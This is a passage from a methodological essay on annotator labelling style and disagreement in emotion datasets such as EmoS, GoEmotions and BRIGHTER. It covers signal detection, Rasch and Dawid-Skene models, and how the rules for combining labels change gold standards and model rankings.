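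Repairs can also introduce faults. MMLU-Pro made MMLU harder by adding wrong options written by a language model. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) reports that some of these options were implausible and others were actually correct. A corrected benchmark therefore needs its own audit. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revision of the expert-level test Humanity's Last Exam, keeps items that auditors can't settle in a separate disputed set for other people to work on.

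### When there is nothing to check against

An audit needs evidence that doesn't depend on the auditor's opinion, such as the database for a database query or the document for a claim about a document. If the guidelines are prescriptive, auditors can also check a label against the written rules, though this shows only whether the annotator followed them.

No such evidence exists for a descriptive question such as "Do you personally find this post hateful?" The dataset records the annotator's opinion, so replacing the label with the opinion of an auditor who disagrees would make the dataset less accurate. An auditor can only check whether the annotator meant to give that answer, for instance by asking again.

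HH-RLHF falls between these cases. An annotator who preferred dangerous instructions to a safe refusal probably made a mistake, since part of the dataset is about harmlessness. If both responses are harmless and one is just wordier, there may be no right answer. Land and Bikel think such pairs are tolerable in training data, where individual preferences average out, but unsuitable for a benchmark that treats each label as the truth.

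The evidence available for checking an emotion label depends on what the benchmark is meant to test. Annotators may label a smiling character "joy" when the rest of the scene shows that the character was frightened. If the benchmark tests whether systems can work out what characters feel, the label is wrong and an auditor should change it. If it instead tests whether systems read a face as viewers would, the rest of the scene is irrelevant, and the only way to check the label is to ask more viewers.

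## How much disagreement comes from labelling style?

E labelled the first film clip "anger, disgust, sadness" and P labelled it "anger". If both saw the same emotions but P listed only the strongest, their low agreement reflects labelling style and is not evidence that the clip is ambiguous or that either of them was careless. Each of the four views of gold labels leads to a different result here. Someone who judges labels by agreement would rewrite the guidelines, a Dawid-Skene model would treat the difference as error, and a soft label would record it as a fact about the clip. Outside evidence could show whether the character felt disgust, but not whether P should have listed it.

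Dataset builders therefore need to know how much of their annotators' disagreement comes from labelling style. The available evidence only partly answers this, because annotators with different labelling habits can produce the same labels as annotators who perceive the items differently.

### Same evidence, different thresholds

Signal detection theory is a model of decisions under uncertainty that psychologists developed in the 1940s and 1950s. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) applies it to people who judge whether online posts break a platform's rules. In this model, a labeller perceives evidence of a violation and reports one only if the evidence exceeds a personal threshold, called a criterion.

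The theory separates how well people tell two kinds of item apart from how much evidence they require. Let *H* be the share of sad clips that an annotator labels "sad" (hits), and *F* the share of other clips that the annotator also labels "sad" (false alarms). *Sensitivity or Criterion* (2026) gives the usual formulas:

sensitivity *d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

criterion *c* = −½ × (z(*H*) + z(*F*))

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A positive criterion means the annotator is conservative.

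Suppose that half of a large set of clips are sad. E applies the label "sad" to 93% of the sad clips and 31% of the others, while P applies it to 69% and 7%. Both have a sensitivity of 2 and are right on 81% of the clips, but E's criterion is −0.5 and P's is +0.5. If they perceive the same evidence, P labels a clip "sad" only if E does too. The table compares E and P with two annotators who have the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion of 0, but misperceive different clips.

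| | Same evidence, different thresholds | Same threshold, independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator says "sad" | 62% | 50% |
| Second annotator says "sad" | 38% | 50% |
| Only the first says "sad" | 24% | 13% |
| Only the second says "sad" | 0% | 13% |
| Percent agreement | 76% | 73% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.54 | 0.47 |

The kappas are similar, but the two kinds of disagreement have different remedies. Adding annotators would average out the independent errors, but it would not remove the effect of thresholds, because the share of votes for "sad" would still depend on how many people like E the project had hired. Clearer instructions about how much sadness justifies the label would help more.

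E and P disagree because their thresholds differ and some clips are ambiguous. They agree on every clip with very strong or very weak evidence, and disagree only on the 24% that fall between their thresholds. Their difference in style would not show in the labels of a dataset without borderline clips, and they would agree even on borderline clips if they had the same threshold and perceived the same evidence.

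A difference in thresholds can also make one annotator look more accurate than another. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which tests how an AI model judges damage to buildings, points out that a lower threshold can raise accuracy without improving discrimination if the benchmark contains many badly damaged buildings. The same applies to people. If 80% of the clips were sad, E would be right on 88% of them and P on 74%, although they are equally good at telling sad clips from the others. If 20% were sad, the figures would be reversed.

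Under this model, we can't tell from the labels whether a person needs less evidence of sadness or perceives more of it. For example, someone with a neutral threshold who perceives half a unit more sadness in every clip than P and E do would give exactly the same labels as E. Researchers also can't compute hits and false alarms without knowing which clips are really sad, so studies of emotion labels usually measure only how often people use each label.

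Rasch models estimate a threshold for each annotator without an answer key. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use one for hate speech, based on a corpus of 50,070 comments that 11,143 people rated on ten questions. For two neighbouring answers to a question, such as "agree" and "strongly agree", the model is

log-odds of the more hateful answer = comment's hatefulness − question's difficulty − rater's severity − threshold for that answer

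A rater with higher severity needs a more hateful comment before giving the stronger answer. If one rater has a 50% chance of giving the stronger answer, a rater one unit more severe has a 27% chance for the same comment.

This version gives each rater one severity for all ten questions, which may be too simple, because a rater can be typical on some labels and reluctant to apply others. Sachdeva and Boudol compared how hateful a comment had to be before nine language models and people gave the more hateful answer. The thresholds were similar for milder questions, such as whether a comment is insulting, but the models' thresholds were much higher for dehumanisation, violence and genocide.

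### Twelve annotators and four styles

EmoS is the most direct attempt to link labelling style to agreement. Guo and colleagues split twelve annotators into four groups of three and gave each group a different set of film and television clips to label. The table covers the labels the annotators chose from the list of 28 emotions.

| Clips | Labels per clip, by annotator | Jaccard overlap between pairs | All three sets identical |
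|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, first 2,499 | 1.84, 1.42, 1.41 | 0.34–0.38 | 8% |
| Chinese, other 1,904 | 1.93, 1.25, 1.51 | 0.41–0.45 | 24% |
| English, first 3,000 | 1.61, 1.40, 1.40 | 0.39–0.45 | 31% |
| English, other 2,000 | 2.31, 1.50, 1.50 | 0.37–0.40 | 9% |

Guo and colleagues describe four styles, based on these figures and the labels each person favoured. E's style is expansive, P's is parsimonious and C's is conservative. Expansive annotators tend to split complex emotions into parts, for instance by labelling remorse as "sadness", "disappointment" and "remorse". The fourth style is sensitivity to social and cognitive labels such as "caring", "disapproval", "confusion" and "realisation". They do not consider any style more correct than the others.

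The styles are descriptions, not the result of a statistical test. Guo and colleagues call annotators expansive if they give more labels than their group's median and parsimonious if they give fewer. In a group of three, the median is the middle annotator's, so almost every group will have someone above it and someone below. A person who averaged 1.5 labels would be typical of the last group and expansive in the third. The styles also overlap, since an annotator can both give few labels and fall back on "neutral".

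Guo and colleagues argue that agreement drops substantially when a group mixes expansive and conservative annotators. The English groups fit this claim. The group with the widest spread of label counts, from 1.50 to 2.31, gave identical sets of labels on 9% of clips, while the group with the narrowest spread did so on 31%. Among the Chinese groups, however, the second had a wider spread than the first but agreed more often.

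The claim is also hard to refute, because Guo and colleagues add that agreement can stay high despite one expansive annotator if the conservative ones share similar decision rules. That would explain the second Chinese group, but it means a mixed group can support the claim whether its agreement is high or low. Four groups are also too few to test the claim, especially as they labelled different clips. For example, annotators chose "neutral" on about 46% of the English clips and 24% of the Chinese ones, and three people can agree on a single "neutral" more easily than on a mixture of emotions.

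Some of the exact-match figures also look doubtful. In the second Chinese group, the three annotators used four or more different labels between them on 1,521 of the 1,904 clips, leaving 383 clips with three or fewer. But the reported exact-match rate of 24% means that they chose identical sets on about 465 clips. If both figures were right, all three would have chosen the same four or more labels on at least 82 clips, which seems unlikely because one of them averaged only 1.25 labels per clip. For the English clips, the percentages imply about 1,110 exact matches, but a separate count that excludes "unsure" gives 686.

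Comparing pairs of annotators within a group is a better test, because they labelled the same clips. In the last English group, two annotators averaged about 1.50 labels per clip and the third averaged 2.31, yet all three pairs had a Jaccard overlap between 0.369 and 0.401. If the number of labels were the main obstacle to agreement, the two with equal averages should have overlapped far more with each other than with the third. In the first English group and the first Chinese group, where two annotators also had nearly equal averages, the highest and lowest overlaps within each group differed by at most 0.06.

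The number of labels people gave therefore seems to explain little of the low overlap in EmoS. The test isn't conclusive, because two people with the same average can still give different numbers of labels on individual clips, and long lists overlap more by chance. The pairs with equal averages also had different preferences. In the last group, one annotator mostly chose "neutral" and the other moved between "joy" and "disapproval". That could also be a difference in style, or they may have seen different emotions.

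The number of labels matters more for exact matches. Among clips where the three answers were not identical, the estimated average overlap was between 0.11 and 0.20 in the first English group and between 0.31 and 0.34 in the second. This estimate excludes the sets of identical answers, which each have an overlap of 1. Many of the second group's mismatches were therefore partial overlaps, as would be expected if an annotator often added labels to an answer that the others shared. Exact match counts each partial overlap as a complete failure, which makes the two groups look more different than they were.

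### Comparing raters on the same items

Öhman and colleagues avoided the problem of different clips by comparing each rater only with others who labelled the same item. They used GoEmotions, the text dataset from which EmoS took its 28 labels. GoEmotions has 211,225 individual annotations from 82 raters and identifies each rater consistently across items.

Their measure is item-adjusted label cardinality. For each item, they take the number of labels a rater gave and subtract the average for the item's other raters, leaving out anyone who marked the text as too unclear to judge. The rater's score is the average of these differences over all the rater's items. On the four film clips, E gave two more labels than the others' average on clip 1, one more on each of clips 2 and 3, and the same number on clip 4, for a score of +1.00. P's differences were −1, −0.5, −1 and 0, for a score of −0.63.

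Among the 76 raters with at least 100 items to compare, scores ran from −0.235 to +1.936, with a median of −0.056. Each score compares a rater with others who labelled the same texts, so receiving more emotional texts would not make a rater look expansive. This is much better evidence than EmoS's that some people habitually give more labels than others.

The differences were small for most raters, however. The middle half ranged from 0.121 labels per item below their co-raters to 0.096 above, so two people at the ends of that range would differ by about one label every five items. The top score came from one person, without whom the maximum is +0.708. A general tendency to give more or fewer labels can therefore explain a large share of the disagreement with a few unusual raters, but little of it between two typical ones.

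The score also depends on who the other raters were. If E had not labelled the film clips, P's only comparisons would have been with C, who gave one label whenever P did, and P's score would have been 0 instead of −0.63. A model that estimates every rater's tendency and every item's number of emotions together, much like a Rasch model, would reduce this problem.

### Boundaries between similar emotions

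Two annotators who give the same number of labels may still divide up emotions differently. One may use "annoyance" for mild anger and "anger" for stronger anger, while the other uses both labels for any outburst. Öhman and colleagues looked for such habits in six pairs of similar emotions: anger and annoyance, fear and nervousness, joy and excitement, sadness and grief, gratitude and admiration, and surprise and realisation.

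For each pair of labels, Öhman and colleagues compared how often a rater chose both with how often others did on the same items. Expansive raters choose both more often for any pair, so the researchers removed the part of the difference that a rater's item-adjusted cardinality predicted. Even then, some raters combined one pair unusually often and another unusually rarely, which a single threshold per person can't explain.

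Chance would also produce some differences, particularly for a rare emotion such as grief. To find out how much of the pattern is habit, Öhman and colleagues could split each rater's items randomly in two and calculate the scores for each half. A rater who habitually merges anger with annoyance should do so in both halves. A difference that appears in both halves might still reflect how the rater perceives emotions as well as how they use the words.

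The two annotators who labelled most of Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea* averaged a similar number of emotions per passage they labelled (2.06 and 2.21). But Öhman and Koufakou report that the two entered the same first emotion on only 42% of passages, so a difference in how many labels they used can't be the main reason for their disagreement.

The two readers chose the same first emotion on 42% of passages and shared at least one emotion on 62%. This rise is only weak evidence that they agreed more than their first labels suggested, because sharing any label is also more likely by chance. Two people who each pick two of eight equally common emotions at random will pick the same first emotion 12.5% of the time and share at least one 46% of the time. After a rough correction for chance, agreement is about 0.34 on the first label and 0.29 on any shared label. Some of the disagreement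 over first labels may still have been only about order, since the guidelines did not say that the first label had to be the strongest emotion.

The two readers treated some emotions as alternatives. When one chose "fear", the other chose "anticipation" 1.52 times as often as usual. But each reader combined the two labels less often than expected by chance, at 0.88 and 0.80 times the chance rate. When a passage described approaching danger, each reader seems to have picked one label or the other. If they had perceived the same evidence and differed only in their thresholds for adding labels, one reader's labels would have been a subset of the other's.

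When one annotator chose "anger", the other chose "disgust" 2.41 times as often as usual, and both tended to use the two labels together. One annotator never combined anger and joy, while the other did so 1.31 times as often as expected, so they had different rules or different readings. Öhman and colleagues acknowledge that choosing one emotion may bring a related one to mind, so the order in which annotators filled in the labels could explain part of these patterns.

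### Presence and intensity

An open list does not distinguish a weak emotion from an absent one. In BRIGHTER, another text dataset that Öhman and colleagues analysed, between five and 30 people rated each of 5,655 English texts for six emotions, scoring the strength of each emotion from 0 (absent) to 3.

Öhman and colleagues measured disagreement over presence as the entropy of the split between ratings of 0 and ratings above 0, which is 0 when everyone agrees and highest when people split evenly. They measured disagreement over intensity as the average difference between ratings above 0, wherever at least three people had given such a rating.

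| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement over presence (entropy) | 0.222 (anger) | 0.457 (fear or anxiety) |
| Disagreement over intensity (share of the maximum difference) | 0.166 (happiness) | 0.217 (sadness) |

Disagreement about whether an emotion was present varied far more from one emotion to another than disagreement about its intensity. Once people recognised an emotion, they disagreed about its intensity to a similar extent whichever emotion it was. The two rows use different scales, so we can't tell from them whether people disagreed more about presence or intensity.

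BRIGHTER also limits how much disagreement we can attribute to some annotators listing fewer emotions than others. Its raters had to score every emotion, including a 0 for those they didn't see, but they still disagreed about which emotions were present. Some of this disagreement may come from different thresholds for giving a 1, which we can check using the existing ratings. If raters perceive roughly the same intensity but have different thresholds, then when they disagree about whether an emotion is present, those who see it should mostly rate it 1. If many rate it 3 while others rate it 0, a small difference in thresholds is not enough to explain the split.

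### When agreement follows the team

If style matters, agreement should depend on who does the labelling as well as on what they label. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) report an example of this in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*. An enthymeme is an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion. For instance, someone who refuses a COVID-19 vaccine because they want children one day relies on the unstated premise that vaccines cause infertility.

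Five trained annotators judged whether tweets about COVID-19 or immigration had an implicit premise, an implicit conclusion or neither. They couldn't all finish the 1,482 tweets, so different teams of three labelled different batches of about 185. Every team used the same guidelines.

| Annotators | Krippendorff's alpha in each batch |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.753, 0.693 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 0.544, 0.381, 0.324 |
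| 3, 4 and 5 | 0.280, 0.218 |

Pastor and Oostdijk conclude that the make-up of the team mattered more than the content of the batches. Differences between teams account for about 89% of the variation in these seven values. Scores for the same team still ranged from 0.324 to 0.544, so the tweets or the annotators' concentration on a given day also made a substantial difference.

No two teams labelled the same batch, so the first team in the table may simply have had easier tweets. A set of 186 tweets that all five annotators labelled gives better evidence. On these, annotators 1, 2 and 3 agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa as high as 0.803 between two of them, while annotators 4 and 5 agreed less well with the others. Since everyone labelled the same tweets, this difference must come from the annotators.

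Annotators 1, 2 and 3 may have shared a threshold for calling something an argument, which would be a difference in style, or they may have understood the guidelines better. Some annotators can also be consistently more careless than others. While developing the guidelines, Pastor and Oostdijk noticed that one volunteer's work got worse in runs of consecutive tweets, especially towards the end of a set, and they did not use that person for the final labelling. Tiredness was also a risk, since annotators reported that their work got worse after about two hours.

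In the batches with the lowest agreement, annotators disagreed partly about what kind of element was missing. When Pastor and Oostdijk merged "implicit premise" and "implicit conclusion" into one label, alpha for the last team rose from 0.280 to 0.388 and from 0.218 to 0.324. Differences in how readily annotators marked enthymemes would not produce this increase. Publishing how often each annotator used each label would help show how much of the remaining disagreement those differences could explain.

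Other researchers attribute similarly low agreement to the items being labelled. In *What's Mine becomes Yours*, Wegmann, van den Broek and Nguyen (2024) asked crowdworkers whether interviewers had paraphrased their guests. Alpha was between 0.19 and 0.32 in three sets of exchanges, and the researchers attribute this to pairs where either answer is plausible. For example, when a guest said that money might help and the host replied that it couldn't hurt, nine of 20 annotators called the reply a paraphrase.

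The exchange is clearly ambiguous, but the nine annotators who chose "paraphrase" may also accept looser paraphrases than the other eleven. If the same nine also chose "paraphrase" on most other borderline exchanges, their looser threshold is a likely explanation. If a different group chose it each time, the votes depended more on how people read each exchange.

### Measuring style in an existing dataset

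Dataset builders can look for labelling style without collecting new labels if they kept the individual records that Öhman and colleagues recommend. If those records have no separate code for missing answers, an annotator who skipped half the clips would appear to use labels very sparingly.

Researchers can begin by calculating each annotator's item-adjusted cardinality, which is how many more or fewer labels they give on average than others give the same clips. Making the same comparison for each label would reveal someone who gives a normal number of labels but uses "neutral" twice as often as others. A bootstrap shows how uncertain each score is, and comparing an annotator's scores on two random halves of the clips shows whether the difference is a habit. An annotator who scores +0.6 on one half and −0.1 on the other may just have had some unusual clips.

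Next, they can sort each pair's mismatches by the distinctions MASI makes. If two people perceive the same evidence and differ only in a general threshold, one person's set of labels will always contain the other's, as E's contained P's. The more mismatches in which each person chose a label the other did not, the less of their disagreement a difference in thresholds can explain. In the car-advert data of Ventirozos and colleagues, most mismatches between people came from omissions.

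These checks usually give an upper limit on how much disagreement comes from labelling style, because differences in skill can produce the same patterns. An annotator who is worse at noticing disgust will also leave it out repeatedly, and their label sets will be subsets of a better annotator's. Only new labels can distinguish style from skill.

### An experiment to separate style from perception

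The most useful experiment would change how annotators report emotions while keeping the annotators and clips the same. They would label some clips by picking from a list and others by answering yes or no for each label, with the format assigned at random. If P noticed disgust but didn't bother to select it from the list, P should say yes when asked about it directly.

Survey researchers have long known that this change of format affects people's answers. Smyth, Dillman and colleagues (2006) ran 16 experimental comparisons of the two formats in *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys*. Smyth, Christian and Dillman (2008) cite a growing body of research in which people endorse significantly more options when they have to answer yes or no to each than when they check all that apply. The size of the effect varies between studies. *Comparison of Select-All-That-Apply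 Items with Yes/No Forced Choice Items* describes one study with an average difference of 24% across 16 options, which was very different from earlier findings.

A question format that produces more answers does not necessarily produce more accurate ones. Pew Research Center's *When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply* (2019) reports a randomised experiment that tested this by asking 4,581 American adults whether they or their families had experienced various misfortunes. Pew found strong evidence that yes-or-no answers were more accurate than selections from a list. However, whether someone has lost a job is a matter of fact. People asked 28 questions about a film clip might start to see emotions that would not otherwise have occurred to them.

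*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) reports the closest existing experiment with AI data. In it, 33 annotators judged 720 pairs of AI responses in two formats, rating each response from 1 to 5 and choosing the better of the two. The same two people judged each pair in both formats. Overall agreement was similar, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for preferences, but the disagreements fell largely on different items. The size of the disagreement on an item in one format had a correlation of only 0.2 with its size in the other, and the sets of strongly disputed items had an overlap of 0.25.

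Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the format than on the items. Their result shows that changing the format can change which items people disagree on, but it probably understates the role of the items. With two people per item, one mistake can create or hide a disagreement. The overlap of 0.25 is also about twice what chance would produce, given that roughly one item in eight or ten was strongly disputed in each format. Nobody repeated the task in the same format, so some of the change may come from people contradicting themselves, as annotators did on about a quarter of items in a study by Abercrombie and colleagues.

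An experiment on emotion labels could avoid these problems with, say, 24 annotators and 200 clips. Each annotator would choose labels from a list for a random half of the clips and answer yes or no for the rest, so each clip would get about twelve answers in each format. Two weeks later, everyone would label the clips again, half in the same format as before and half in the other. The repeats in the same format would show how often people change their answers anyway.

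Both formats should offer the same labels. Answering 28 questions about each of 100 clips would tire annotators, so the researchers could use ten labels per clip. Most would be labels that people chose in a pilot study, and a few would be emotions that nobody in the pilot chose. An annotator who often says yes to those few is probably inclined to say yes whatever the clip shows.

The main result would be how far the gap between expansive and parsimonious annotators closes:

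share of the gap due to reporting = 1 − (gap with yes-or-no questions ÷ gap with a list)

| | E, labels per clip | P, labels per clip | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking from a list | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Yes or no, if P mostly leaves emotions out | 2.3 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Yes or no, if P mostly judges them absent | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

In the first yes-or-no case, 80% of the gap comes from how P reports emotions, but only 10% does in the second. The researchers should also check which labels P adds. If they are mostly the ones E chose for the same clips, P and E saw much the same things. If P adds others, the two may end up with similar numbers of labels but still agree on few of them.

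Annotators can still apply different thresholds to yes-or-no questions, since P may require more disgust than E before saying yes. Also asking for a rating from 0 to 3 would help identify this. If E and P rank the clips in nearly the same order of disgust, but P says yes only at 2 or above, they differ mainly in their thresholds. If their rankings differ, they are responding to different things in the clips.

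Even with ratings, a constant difference in how strongly two people perceive an emotion would look the same as a difference in how they use the scale. This hardly matters for a benchmark, because in either case the builders can show annotators a few example clips with the least disgust that should count, then check whether E's and P's labels move closer together.

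## How does the rule for combining labels change the gold standard and model scores?

When E and P label in different styles, the rule for combining labels determines which of them the gold standard resembles more. The usual rules for sets of labels differ in how many votes a label needs. The union keeps labels that at least one annotator chose. Majority voting, applied to each label separately, keeps labels that more than half chose. The intersection keeps only labels that everyone chose.

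The table applies the three rules to the four film clips, with C's "unsure" on clip 3 counted as a missing answer.

| Clip | Union | Majority | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | anger, disgust, sadness | anger | anger |
| 2 | joy, surprise, neutral | joy | none |
| 3 | sadness, fear | sadness | sadness |
| 4 | joy | joy | joy |

On clip 2, the union is contradictory because "neutral" means that the clip shows no particular emotion. The intersection is empty, so no system's answer can match it.

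### How a ranking can reverse

One system might label clip 1 "anger, disgust, sadness" and another might label it "anger". Against the union, the first system has an F1 of 1. The second has perfect precision but finds only one of the three labels, so its F1 is 0.5. Against the majority label, the first system's F1 falls to 0.5 because two of its three labels now count as wrong, and the second system's F1 rises to 1.

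The same reversal appears in the average over all four clips:

| Gold standard | System that answers like E | System that answers like P |
|---|---|---|
| Clip 1, union | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Clip 1, majority | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| All four clips, union | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| All four clips, majority | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Using the union of all annotators' labels as the gold standard favours people and systems that give many labels. In the first group of Chinese clips in EmoS, the three annotators averaged 1.84, 1.42 and 1.41 labels per clip, and their union averaged 3.68. If we scored the annotators against that union, all three would have perfect precision, because it contains every label they gave. Their recall would be their number of labels divided by the union's, or 50%, 39% and 38%. Their F1 scores would be 0.67, 0.56 and 0.55, which differ only because they gave different numbers of labels.

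When the list of available labels is short, using the union of annotators' choices as the gold standard can even give a high score to a system that selects every label. Öhman and Koufakou used unions as their hard labels for Hemingway's novel. One passage ends "First you borrow. Then you beg." The first annotator chose fear, sadness and trust, the second chose disgust, and the third chose anticipation, joy and trust. The union contains six of the eight available emotions, so a system that always answers with all eight would get an F1 of 0.86 on this passage. A system that answered only "trust", the one label with two votes, would get 0.29. If the majority label were the gold standard instead, the first system would get 0.22 and the second would get 1.

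### Precision and recall in EmoS

Two of the models that Guo and colleagues tested on the 28 emotions differ in the same way as E and P. Qwen-3, which they had fine-tuned on EmoS, had higher recall than Gemini 3 on every label and lower precision on every label. Averaged over the 28 labels, their results were:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
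| Qwen-3, fine-tuned | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Guo and colleagues keep these labels as vote shares and do not state how many votes an emotion needed to count as correct. The models' F1 scores differ by only 0.02, so this threshold could easily determine which model scores higher. Some of Qwen's extra labels count as correct if one vote is enough, but most of the extra labels become false positives if an emotion needs all three votes.

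Qwen was fine-tuned on 80% of EmoS, so it may also have learned how many labels the dataset's items usually have. Gemini had no such training. Some of Qwen's higher recall may therefore come from matching the dataset's labelling style rather than from recognising emotions better.

### A model for each label

Vote-counting rules give a label the same weight whether it comes from an annotator who applies many labels or one who applies few. The Dawid-Skene model can weight them differently if each label is treated as a separate yes-or-no question. For each annotator and label, it estimates how often the annotator applies the label to clips with the emotion (the hit rate) and leaves it off clips without the emotion (the correct-rejection rate). It estimates these rates together with the label's frequency, using expectation-maximisation.

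Suppose 20% of clips are sad. Two expansive annotators each have a hit rate of 0.90 and a correct-rejection rate of 0.60, and a parsimonious annotator has rates of 0.50 and 0.98. On one clip, only the two expansive annotators choose "sadness", so majority voting keeps the label.

The odds of sadness before anyone answers are 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. Each expansive annotator's "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.90 ÷ 0.40 = 2.25, because these annotators give the label to 90% of sad clips but also to 40% of clips that aren't sad. The parsimonious annotator left the label out, which multiplies the odds by 0.50 ÷ 0.98 = 0.51. The final odds are 0.25 × 2.25 × 2.25 × 0.51 = 0.65, so the probability of sadness is 0.65 ÷ 1.65 = 0.39, and the model would drop the label. A "yes" from the parsimonious annotator would have multiplied the odds by 0.50 ÷ 0.02 = 25.

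On the original four clips, the labels that the model gives a probability above one half are the same ones that majority voting keeps. This assumes that E has the expansive rates, P and C have the parsimonious ones, and every label has a frequency of 0.2. The label closest to the one-half cutoff is "neutral" on clip 2, with a probability of 0.35. At these rates, the two methods always agree when one expansive and two parsimonious annotators all answer.

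With two expansive annotators and one parsimonious one, the four rules produce very different gold standards. This table is based on the assumptions that the annotators err independently and that the model has the correct rates.

| Rule | Clips labelled "sadness" | Share of those labels that are correct | Share of sad clips found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union | 72% | 28% | 99.5% |
| Majority | 32% | 57% | 90% |
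| Dawid-Skene, probability above 0.5 | 11% | 91% | 49.5% |
| Intersection | 8% | 97% | 40.5% |

Majority voting labels too many clips "sadness" and the model labels too few, but the model makes fewer errors in total (11% of clips, compared with 16%). On 21% of clips, only the expansive annotators chose "sadness". The model drops the label from all of these clips and is wrong on 39% of them. Keeping the model's probabilities avoids this loss, and their average over all clips is exactly 20%, the true frequency of "sadness".

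Something similar seems to have happened in VGGSounder, the benchmark of relabelled video clips. Zverev and colleagues treated each combination of clip, label and modality (sound or picture) as a yes-or-no question. They noticed that the Dawid-Skene model deleted too many common labels, such as speech and wind noise.

A cut-off at one half could cause this. If they fitted all the questions together, using a single frequency for all labels could also cause it, because a common label would start from too low a probability. In the sadness example, raising the frequency from 0.20 to 0.40 raises the disputed label's probability from 0.39 to 0.63.

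Zverev and colleagues asked Gemini 3.5 Flash to review the common labels on which the Dawid-Skene model and majority voting differed. They checked its proposals and accepted all of them, so the final gold labels depend partly on a model from the same family as three of the systems they tested.

### When expansive annotators make the same choices

The figure of 0.39 depends on knowing the annotators' rates. When the model estimates those rates from the labels alone, it assumes that annotators' answers are independent once the true label is known, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the key assumption. Two expansive annotators may violate this assumption by adding "sadness" to the same clips, for instance whenever someone speaks quietly.

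The table shows what the model would estimate from a very large number of clips. The columns differ only in how much the expansive annotators' answers overlap, and the true frequency and the annotators' true rates are the same as before. In the middle column, the second expansive annotator gives the same answer as the first on a random half of the clips and answers independently on the rest.

| Model's estimate | Independent answers | Same answer on a random half | Always the same answer |
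|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of sadness | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Expansive annotators' hit rate | 0.90 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Expansive annotators' correct-rejection rate | 0.60 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Parsimonious annotator's hit rate | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Probability of sadness if only the expansive two choose it | 0.39 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Actual share of those clips that are sad | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

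When the expansive annotators' answers overlap, the model treats their broad use of the label as correct and estimates that the parsimonious annotator misses most sad clips. It assigns higher probabilities to the disputed labels as they become less likely to be correct. As in the earlier example with easy and hard items, checking the model's fit would not reveal the problem.

*A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) describes the Dawid-Skene method as "a popularity contest for labels" because it scores annotators by how well they agree with their peers. This description is accurate when two of three annotators share a habit, but a little too harsh when annotators err independently, since the method recovers all the rates correctly in the first column.

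Expert labels can reveal a habit that the annotators share. Zverev and colleagues held the labels of their expert-labelled clips constant while fitting the model, and used each crowdworker's answers on those clips to set that person's starting error rates. Even a few expert labels would help in the sadness example. If experts labelled 20 of the disputed clips in the middle column, they would find sadness in about six, while the model would predict it in about 19.

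### Omissions, competing labels and combinations

A yes-or-no model treats every omission alike, although labels can be omitted for different reasons. Wu (2026), in *Split the Labor*, studies systems in which an AI model reads many sources separately, gives each at most one label, and then combines its findings. Wu points out that choosing a competing label is stronger evidence against a label than choosing none. He therefore proposes recording, for each label, whether the AI model chose it, chose another one or abstained. His argument is mathematical, and he has not tested it in a running system.

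The distinction could reverse the result for the disputed "sadness" label. Suppose that the parsimonious annotator answers as follows:

| Answer | If the clip is sad | If it is not | Effect on the odds of sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sadness" | 50% | 2% | × 25 |
| Another label | 20% | 68% | × 0.29 |
| "Unsure" | 30% | 30% | × 1 |

The yes-or-no version combines the last two rows, so it multiplies the odds by 0.51 and gives a probability of 0.39 whether the annotator named another emotion or was unsure. With the rows kept apart, the probability is 0.27 if the annotator named another emotion and 0.56 if the annotator was unsure.

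Some competing labels also count against sadness more than others. "Neutral" rules sadness out by definition, but "disappointment" often occurs with it. A model that handles each label separately can't use these relationships. If half of all disappointed clips are also sad, the starting frequency for such a clip should be 0.5 instead of 0.2, and two expansive votes against one omission would give a 0.72 probability of sadness. If only 5% of joyful clips are sad, the same votes on a joyful clip would give 0.12.

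Wei, Zeng and Yin (2017), in *Multi-Label Annotation Aggregation in Crowdsourcing*, developed models that jointly estimate annotators' reliability and the links between labels. They found that a mixture model, which sorts items into hidden groups with their own label frequencies, captured these links well. For example, anger and disgust might both be common in a group of items about quarrels. The paper's methods outperformed the alternatives on real datasets.

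Majority voting also does not account for these links, and can produce a combination that no annotator chose. If three annotators answer "anger, disgust", "disgust, sadness" and "anger, sadness", each emotion gets two votes and the gold set contains all three. On a benchmark of mixed feelings, a model would then have to give all three emotions to match the gold set.

### Combined labels that follow nobody's rule

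Combined labels can also be inconsistent from one item to the next, because different annotators may be in the majority each time. Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors*, tested whether this affects language models. They gave six models 45 labelled examples and asked them to label new texts for emotions or for moral concerns such as fairness and authority. The examples' labels were either one annotator's or the combined labels, and they scored the models against labels from the same source.

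In 11 of 12 comparisons, covering six models on two datasets, the model matched the combined labels less well than it matched most individual annotators' labels. One annotator often chose "authority" when a text merely mentioned an authority figure. A model can learn that habit from examples, but it can't predict when the others will outvote that annotator.

The evidence is correlational, and each test set had no more than 100 texts. The models, which ranged from LLaMA-2 to GPT-4o mini, are also old. A smaller model trained on many more of the combined labels did much better than any of them, so the labels contain patterns a system can learn. Even so, part of a system's error on a benchmark may come from labels that don't follow any one person's reading of the guidelines.

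### Do rankings change in practice?

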